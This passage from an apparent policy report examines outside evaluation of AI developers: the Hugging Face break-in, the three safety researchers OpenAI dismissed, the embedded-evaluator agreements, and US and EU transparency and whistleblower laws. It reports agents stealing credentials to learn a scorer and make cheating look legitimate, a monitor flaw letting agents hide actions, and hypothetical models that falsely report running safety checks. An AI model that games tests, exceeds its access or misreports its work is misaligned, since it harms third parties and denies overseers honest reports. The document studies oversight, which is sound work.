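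Requiring developers to give investigators access would not determine what the investigators may publish. A law could require a developer to hand over every transcript and still let the developer limit publication to thirty excerpts.

### What say Hugging Face had

Hugging Face was also an affected party, because the agents had taken credentials and private data from its systems. OpenAI held the records of the attack, but it had no right to consent to the publication of Hugging Face's secrets, just as the developer in the invented example has no right to consent for the bank.

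The terms on publication were between OpenAI and the investigators. The investigators' detailed account of the drafting mentions no review by Hugging Face. They protected some outsiders by omitting the names of services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident and by concealing the name of at least one Hugging Face account. OpenAI's report similarly withholds the name of a company whose service the agents had used, calling it "Organization 1". These protections do not seem to have rested on a right that the outsiders could enforce against the investigators.

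Hugging Face's influence came mainly from its freedom to publish its own account. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. On 29 July it published a timeline, which Forlini found more technical than the report OpenAI published a month later. OpenAI had the right to redact only non-public information from the investigators' report, so it could not remove anything that Hugging Face had already made public.

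Hugging Face, which did not have the agents' transcripts, inferred in its timeline that the agents had expected to find the test's solutions on its site (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators, however, found from the transcripts that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, about 60 seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked so that their cheating would look legitimate, and about 30 seemed to be after solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

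Hugging Face had an interest in knowing why the agents attacked it, and the answer depended on records that only OpenAI could release. Future agreements could let the victim review a draft of the findings and ask for its own secrets to be removed. The victim should not be able to block findings about the developer, and the developer should not use the victim's secrets as an excuse to withhold information about itself.

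### The three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. Balesni has said he also worked on investigating the attack.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". thezvi quotes this statement from the *Wall Street Journal*, whose sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI later said they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after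 ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a public statement of 9 October in which OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

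Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Wang's case concerned what she had looked at rather than what she had shared. She wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

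Outsiders cannot determine who is right. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the first reports did not identify the information or the organisation that received it. OpenAI's later statements did not either, and METR declined to comment. thezvi found that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, given the company's track record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence of what these three people did. OpenAI may have good legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private, but doing so leaves other employees unsure what they are allowed to share.

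### Who can share, and who can consent

When a developer agrees to share information with an evaluator, the employee who can hand over a document is often not the one who can approve its publication. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Hugging Face investigation, researchers answered questions and gathered data, while the investigators attribute the redactions simply to "OpenAI". A technical contact in Korbak's position would need permission to share a great deal, but might have no authority over the text of the published report.

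If such a contact tells the investigators more than he should, the harm is limited, because OpenAI can still redact the information before publication and the investigators would be expected to keep it confidential in the meantime. That is a good reason to be lenient about mistakes made in good faith, and OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of them. An employee who sends the same information to an organisation with no such agreement could do much more damage, even with good motives. OpenAI has not said publicly which kind of sharing it alleges.

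The evaluator cannot see the developer's internal rules, and it will normally assume that its official contact is allowed to share what he sends. If the developer later decides that he shared too much, the evaluator cannot forget the information, and some of its conclusions may depend on it. An agreement could avoid this problem by treating anything the named contact provides as authorised. The developer would then bear the risk of its employee's mistakes, which seems fair, since it chose the contact and can train him.

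Staff may hold back even when their employer has agreed to cooperate, if they think they might be fired for speaking freely to an evaluator. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals, employees who do not know those reasons may decide it is safest to tell the next investigators very little.

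The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. To be useful, the rules would need to specify what staff may share without asking and who decides about everything else. That person would have to answer quickly, because investigators may have only two days on site. Whistleblower laws can protect some employees who reveal a danger without permission, but Korbak says he was doing a job that OpenAI had given him.

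## Evaluators working inside OpenAI: the November 2026 agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from four outside organisations would work inside the company and examine some of its unreleased models. The organisations were METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside a model as it works). Apollo and Transluce had negotiated more freedom to publish than testers had under the contract terms OpenAI released in 2025. Within three weeks, however, Apollo's head of research complained publicly that OpenAI would let his team examine only one part of one model's training.

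### Promises in September, bargaining in October

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Like METR, Apollo was also concerned about failures while a company is using a new model internally, when the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as how widely it monitors its agents. Apollo therefore wanted "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the developer with the same access as its employees.

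Anthropic pledged to let in evaluators of this kind, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed with a promise of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also promised evaluators editorial freedom. But OpenAI added that evaluators and developers should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information, Reuters reported. The later disagreements have mostly been about these conditions, though they sound routine.

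At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how the evaluations should work, so even a short review on the developer's own terms might satisfy it. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the four agreements, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi noticed, and the pledge is much harder to meet than the accord.

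Reuters reported that in early October both companies were still privately asking for strict control over publication. One measure under discussion to keep trade secrets from rivals was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Their presence might also discourage other staff from speaking frankly.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may have been accurate for some. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

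Anthropic still reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators, which could affect Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, it may be able to block Faculty's first report, and readers would need to know that before relying on a favourable one. METR was less likely to be treated as new because it had already reviewed Anthropic's reports.

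OpenAI assured Reuters that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Its terms in the summer were more restrictive. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

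Even so, the summary revealed serious flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, and readers could not tell whether other findings were missing.

Mikita Balesni was one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. He wrote that in his last week there he saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more. thezvi quotes his account.

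### The four agreements

The terms for Apollo and Transluce come mainly from their own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. thezvi quotes Apollo's publication terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on its access. The terms for METR and Goodfire come from press accounts that quote the announcements, and a dash in the table marks a term those accounts omit. "Reinforcement learning" is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

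| | Apollo | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would detect it | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The internal workings of models during training |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December | – | – |
| Access | Code, data, training records and intermediate versions of models, within agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
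| Payment | General policy is to charge market rates | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | General policy is to take no funding from AI companies | – |
| Who picks staff | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team | – | – |
| Review before publication | OpenAI may request redactions | OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions | – | – |
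| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – | – |
| What the evaluator may not publish | What employees tell it, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Any result about an internal-only model | – | – |

*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) sets out Apollo's payment policy and also rules out fees that depend on the result. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but it could lose the follow-up that it and OpenAI intend, an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. That assessment would let Transluce see more models and learn how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. The details are not final, so Transluce may be writing its report on the pilot while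 it negotiates the more valuable assessment.

METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

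Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is harder to count as an outside check. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience", although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

None of this amounts to the access Altman promised, and Transluce wrote that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed really able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at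 all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could give each evaluator different terms. The evaluators' different tasks justify some of the differences in terms, but they do not explain why one evaluator may report on unreleased models and another may not.

### The bar on redacting unfavourable findings

The four publication devices in these agreements are easiest to judge by applying them to a finding that OpenAI would want to keep private. Suppose that OpenAI's staff can use the model in the invented example but the public cannot. An evaluator discovers that the model skips safety checks but reports having run them, and that OpenAI's own tests had missed this.

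If Apollo made the discovery, OpenAI could ask it to remove the finding only by pointing to something confidential, not simply because the finding looked bad. It would be easy to show that the training notes and details of the model's design were confidential, but much harder to show this for the bare conclusion that one of OpenAI's models misreports its safety checks.

The word "simply" weakens the rule, because a company that wants to avoid embarrassment can usually find another reason. Almost every detail of an unreleased model is confidential. OpenAI might accept the conclusion but ask Apollo to remove the model's name, the transcripts and how often the model skipped checks. Readers would then not know whether it skipped them once in ten thousand tasks or once in three.

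Apollo is allowed to describe how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR's redaction summary statement in the Frontier Risk Report covered only what mattered to METR's own conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, an evaluator that was still fully confident in a finding could warn readers that redactions had left them unable to check it.

UA.News reports a similar promise about access. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will find this promise harder to enforce than the one about redactions, because it can judge a request to cut a passage it wrote but not a decision to withhold a document it has never seen.

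If Transluce made the same discovery, a promise like Apollo's would not help, because Transluce is not allowed to publish any results, good or bad, about internal-only models. OpenAI would not have to request a redaction or give a reason. The ban is less even-handed than it may look, because it binds only Transluce, and OpenAI could still publish its own favourable results about the same model.

OpenAI could also delay publication. The protocols listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, this term means a delay that lets a company fix a flaw before attackers hear of it. Such a delay makes sense for a sequence of prompts that removes the model's refusals, but little sense for the conclusion that the model deceives its testers, because an attacker can hardly use that.

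### Formal attestation

Suppose Apollo first hears about the skipped checks from an engineer whom OpenAI has authorised to talk to it. Apollo may publish information based on that conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it, in effect confirming it as the company's own statement, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo would therefore first look for the skipped checks in the records it already has. If it found them, it would not need the attestation, though OpenAI could still request redactions.

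If Apollo's agreed access does not cover the relevant records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. OpenAI may decline, in which case Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is sensible because an engineer may misremember or have incomplete information, and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark by its staff. A formal statement also gives the company a reason to check its facts, as Anthropic did when METR questioned its assurance about training.

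An attestation request is risky for the engineer, though, because it shows OpenAI what somebody has told Apollo. OpenAI may be able to work out who, since both sides must keep a record of formal conversations. If an employee who is not on the authorised list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. After the dismissals, engineers have good reason not to volunteer anything that isn't already in the records. Yet, as Von Arx argued, they are most useful to an evaluator when they point out what it has missed.

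How much a reported refusal reveals depends on how specific Apollo may be, which its summary of its terms does not settle. If Apollo can write that OpenAI declined to attest to whether an internal model had falsified safety checks, most readers will guess that it had. They will not know whether the matter was serious if Apollo can write only that OpenAI declined one attestation. Even a specific refusal would not prove that the model had falsified checks, because OpenAI might decline for an innocent reason, such as being unable to confirm the engineer's account in time.

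An attestation would not free Transluce to publish the finding. Even if OpenAI confirmed every detail, the result would still concern an internal-only model.

### The right to describe one's own limits

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and will report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It has already publicly disclosed the ban on internal-only results.

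This early warning is useful, but it matters that it was written before Transluce had any results. Transluce's task is to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect bad behaviour. Suppose it collects 100 cases of deception by released models and 100 by the internal-only model, and OpenAI's tests catch 90 of the first group and 30 of the second. The tests have caught 60% of all the cases, but Transluce is allowed to publish only the 90% figure.

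A careful reader would know that the 90% applied only to released models. But the warning would have read the same even if the tests had caught 99 of the internal model's 100 deceptions. To correct the false impression, Transluce would need to add that its unpublished results had changed its view of the tests.

It is unclear whether Transluce may do this. Transluce writes that it can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted our conclusions", but this statement appears in its discussion of redactions, before it turns to the ban on internal-only results. OpenAI could argue that such a disclosure would itself reveal a result about an internal-only model. If OpenAI won that argument, Transluce would do better to omit the 90% than to publish it alone.

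The ban might end if OpenAI released the model, since it would no longer be internal-only. Transluce's announcement does not specify whether the ban depends on a model's status when it is tested or when the findings are published. OpenAI might also release an altered version and treat the one Transluce tested as internal for ever, as it might under its contract for suppliers.

### The unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee

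Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would therefore learn that the internal model deceives its testers and that OpenAI's tests caught only 30% of the cases, even though Transluce cannot publish that finding.

This is the strongest of the four devices for this finding because it does not depend on what OpenAI's managers are willing to disclose, so they could not give the committee only the good results. The committee could ask the managers why the tests had failed and whether staff should be using the model. For many safety problems, getting the full evidence to people who can demand a fix matters more than publishing it.

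The committee also hears disputes about access or redactions. Transluce first takes a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee, or raise it with the committee directly. The committee has the unredacted report, which should help it judge whether a passage is really sensitive. But the committee oversees OpenAI on behalf of the foundation and is not the kind of outside arbitrator that Brundage and colleagues propose.

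Nothing in Transluce's announcement requires the committee to reply, act or tell anyone else. If the committee judged the risk acceptable, the public would not learn that the risk had existed. A company in Hugging Face's position could not take precautions against a model it had never heard of, so the committee's knowledge would protect it only if the committee acted.

### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

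In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had reduced the scope of Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report.

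Chen said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He confirmed that it was a reinforcement learning run and that "largest" referred to computing power. Chen and Meinke seem to agree on roughly what OpenAI has offered, but they disagree about whether it is a starting point or the whole assessment. Neither identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

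The largest run is a reasonable place to begin. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. A very long run may therefore show the problem at its worst, so OpenAI does not appear to have picked an easy case.

But Apollo agreed to assess four claims in two stages, and one run cannot support them all. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Records of the largest run would help with the first claim, at least for one model, and perhaps with the last. They could not show what other models did when OpenAI's staff used them. Outside experts told TechCrunch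 that such a narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' intentions.

The agreed scope of an evaluation can keep a finding out of a report more completely than redaction can. Suppose OpenAI has two internal-only models, and only the second skips its safety checks. If the scope covers only the first, Apollo never sees the second model's records. Apollo then has no unfavourable finding for OpenAI to redact and no reason to seek an attestation, and an unredacted report sent to the committee would not contain the finding either. This could happen without bad faith, since OpenAI might not know about the second model's behaviour.

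Apollo would still have the right to describe the limits. Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memorandum that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would embarrass OpenAI, so the company has a reason to widen the scope first. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied far more transcripts after the investigators warned that they would have to describe the gaps.

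Meinke applied this pressure in public and near the start of the work, when OpenAI could still change the scope. Doing so can damage OpenAI's goodwill, which Apollo needs for the rest of its access. In his reply, Chen treated a public description of the limits as a bargaining tactic. His complaint is understandable, since a company may hesitate to make a provisional offer if it expects to read about it online. But if evaluators keep quiet until the final report, they will have no time left to use any access they gain by criticizing the limits.

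Outsiders could judge the dispute better if they could see what Apollo asked for and how OpenAI answered. Transluce has promised to publish such a record for its own pilot. Apollo's final report has no announced date, and its talks with OpenAI had not concluded as of 5 December.

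## AI laws that limit what companies and contracts can withhold

Apollo could complain publicly about its access to OpenAI, but no law entitled it to more access. The first statutes on advanced AI mainly require developers to publish certain information about risk, limit what developers may redact, and forbid agreements that would stop some employees from going to the authorities. They protect evaluators much less, especially before a model's release.

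### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

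A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks, including how it uses outside assessors. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, also requires the developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, along with their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could meet the last requirement by writing that two outside organisations had tested the model for six weeks. It would have to summarise what they found only if their tests formed part of its own assessment.

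The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, so it may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the full text for five years. In the invented example, the developer could redact the training notes as trade secrets, the sequence of prompts for public safety, and the bank's account records if privacy law required it.

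However, the developer decides which redactions are necessary. SB 53 does not require an outsider to check them on the public's behalf, as METR did for Anthropic's reports. Nor does it require the developer to send the full text to the state, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. And because the law requires only summaries, a developer can often leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything or having to explain the omission.

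The ban on misleading statements may help more. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If an evaluator has told a developer that its model fakes safety checks, the developer will struggle to claim good faith if it then publishes a statement that the model performs them reliably. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face these duties.

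SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a contract with CAISI, which tests AI for the federal government, could therefore override a Californian duty to publish. It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements count as contracts for this purpose, since the early ones were memoranda of understanding.

### Incident reports that the public cannot read

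Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

California's freedom-of-information law does not apply to any of these reports. The legislature exempted them because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers even harmless reports, and nobody has to weigh the public interest in releasing them. From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Officials may also pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies,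 after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Most kinds involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. Deception by a model counts without any injury only if the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. In the invented example, that exclusion could rule out the evaluator's own results. The bank's trial was not such a test, but the model deceived the bank rather than its developer. The developer could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

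In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside companies, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose wider reporting that would include such incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also concluded that California needs to ensure the government is told enough about serious incidents. The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law, and compulsory testing would not by itself let the testers publish their findings.

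Two other Californian laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September, deal with outside auditors. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate expert "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. The second, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors must give the client a report that describes any gaps in their evidence or access, but nobody has to publish it.

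An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written authorisation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists the exceptions, which included an official inquiry from a regulator. The final law contains neither the ban nor the exceptions, so what auditors can disclose usually depends on the contract. Clients therefore have no statutory veto over disclosure, but auditors also lack a clear right to answer a regulator's questions.

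In June, Anthropic had proposed giving evaluators more freedom to publish. Under its plan, an evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish what it liked, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the proposal, but neither Californian law adopted it.

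### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended law closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's financial regulator will also have broad power to make and enforce rules. This could matter for publication, because the regulator can ask for more detail without a new statute.

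In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in January 2028. The developer, not the auditor, redacts the report, on much the same grounds as in California. It then publishes the redacted report with a summary and sends the state the same version (DLA Piper, 2026). Officials who suspect that a redaction hides something would therefore need some other power to see the original. Still, if an auditor concluded that a developer had broken its own safety rules, the developer would find it hard to argue that this conclusion alone was a trade secret.

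Congress could override all three laws. President Trump discouraged state regulation of AI in a December 2025 executive order, but SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

### What European regulators get to see

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, handles redaction better than the Illinois law. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report within three months of receiving it. Article 42 lets a platform remove information from the public version if it is confidential or would create security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. But the platform must send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. The platform still decides at first what the public sees, but regulators with the power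 to object can compare the two versions.

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for the most capable general-purpose models, through a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, with redactions only where national-security law requires them. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

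The code also requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Signatories must include any available reports from those evaluators in their report to the AI Office, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A strict non-disclosure agreement could therefore limit what the regulator receives.

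Its protection for evaluators who test a model already on the market is stronger than anything in American law. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. The evaluators must act in good faith and may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but that procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless exceptional circumstances make a longer delay necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

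The code's limit is a fixed review period, like the University of California's, with an exception for danger. OpenAI's published contract terms have no such limit, though they mostly concern tests before release. An evaluator probably could not sue a company for breaking the code, because the code is not a contract with evaluators, but could complain to the AI Office.

In the United States, researchers who test models without the developer's permission rely mostly on the developer's goodwill. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research as hacking, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI models from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

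Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, except in the cases of free expression and wrongdoing that the Trade Secrets Directive allows. Paragraph 4, reproduced by DATUREX (2024), adds that this duty does not affect officials' rights or obligations concerning "the dissemination of warnings". Officials can therefore use any powers they have under other rules to warn the public about a dangerous model, even if its developer objects. The paragraph gives them no new powers, however, and unlike the NTSB's regulations, it does not specify how much of a trade secret they may reveal.

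This is the Act's wording as adopted in 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how authorities and companies apply it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of the pressure for whistleblower protection in AI came from a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he doubted OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

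A promise not to criticise a company is broader than a duty of confidentiality because it can stop a former employee from pointing out weaknesses in a safety report that is already public. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have existed. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, unless it was mutual.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported a second complaint, which employees had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. This would have given OpenAI a veto over reports to the government as well as over publication. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

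An SEC rule already bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. The rule protects evaluators as well as employees, but only if the problem involves something like misleading investors, which a dangerous model may not.

In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees were among those who signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wanted companies to allow staff to disclose risks publicly if other ways of raising them had failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that Newsom vetoed. SB 53, which followed it, protects reports to the authorities but not public disclosure.

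### Whom whistleblower laws protect

SB 53 forbids a developer from making or enforcing a contract, including a non-disclosure agreement, that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or violations of the law. It also forbids retaliation against a covered employee who makes such a report. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate.

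If an employee shows that their report contributed to a developer's decision to punish them, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. The employee can also ask a court for an order while the case continues. California's general whistleblower law gives other employees some protection if they report lawbreaking to the government.

The section would not help someone in Tomek Korbak's position who told an outside evaluator too much, because the evaluator is not on the list of permitted recipients, even if the employee's job was to talk to it. The section also does not cover an engineer who does not work on safety but happens to notice a danger. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified.

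The section may not protect an evaluator's own staff. They could argue that it does, because the definition of a covered employee does not specify the employer, and people at METR or Apollo are responsible for assessing these risks. But a developer must notify its covered employees of their rights, either by a notice in its workplaces or in writing each year, and a large developer must also give them a way to report dangers internally, which suggests that the legislature meant the developer's staff. An evaluator would be unwise to break a contract by relying on the broader reading.

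EU law gives more protection to people outside the company. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, the self-employed and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so an evaluator's staff would normally qualify if they learned of the breach through their work. It also protects the organisation they work for against retaliation, and no contract can waive these rights.

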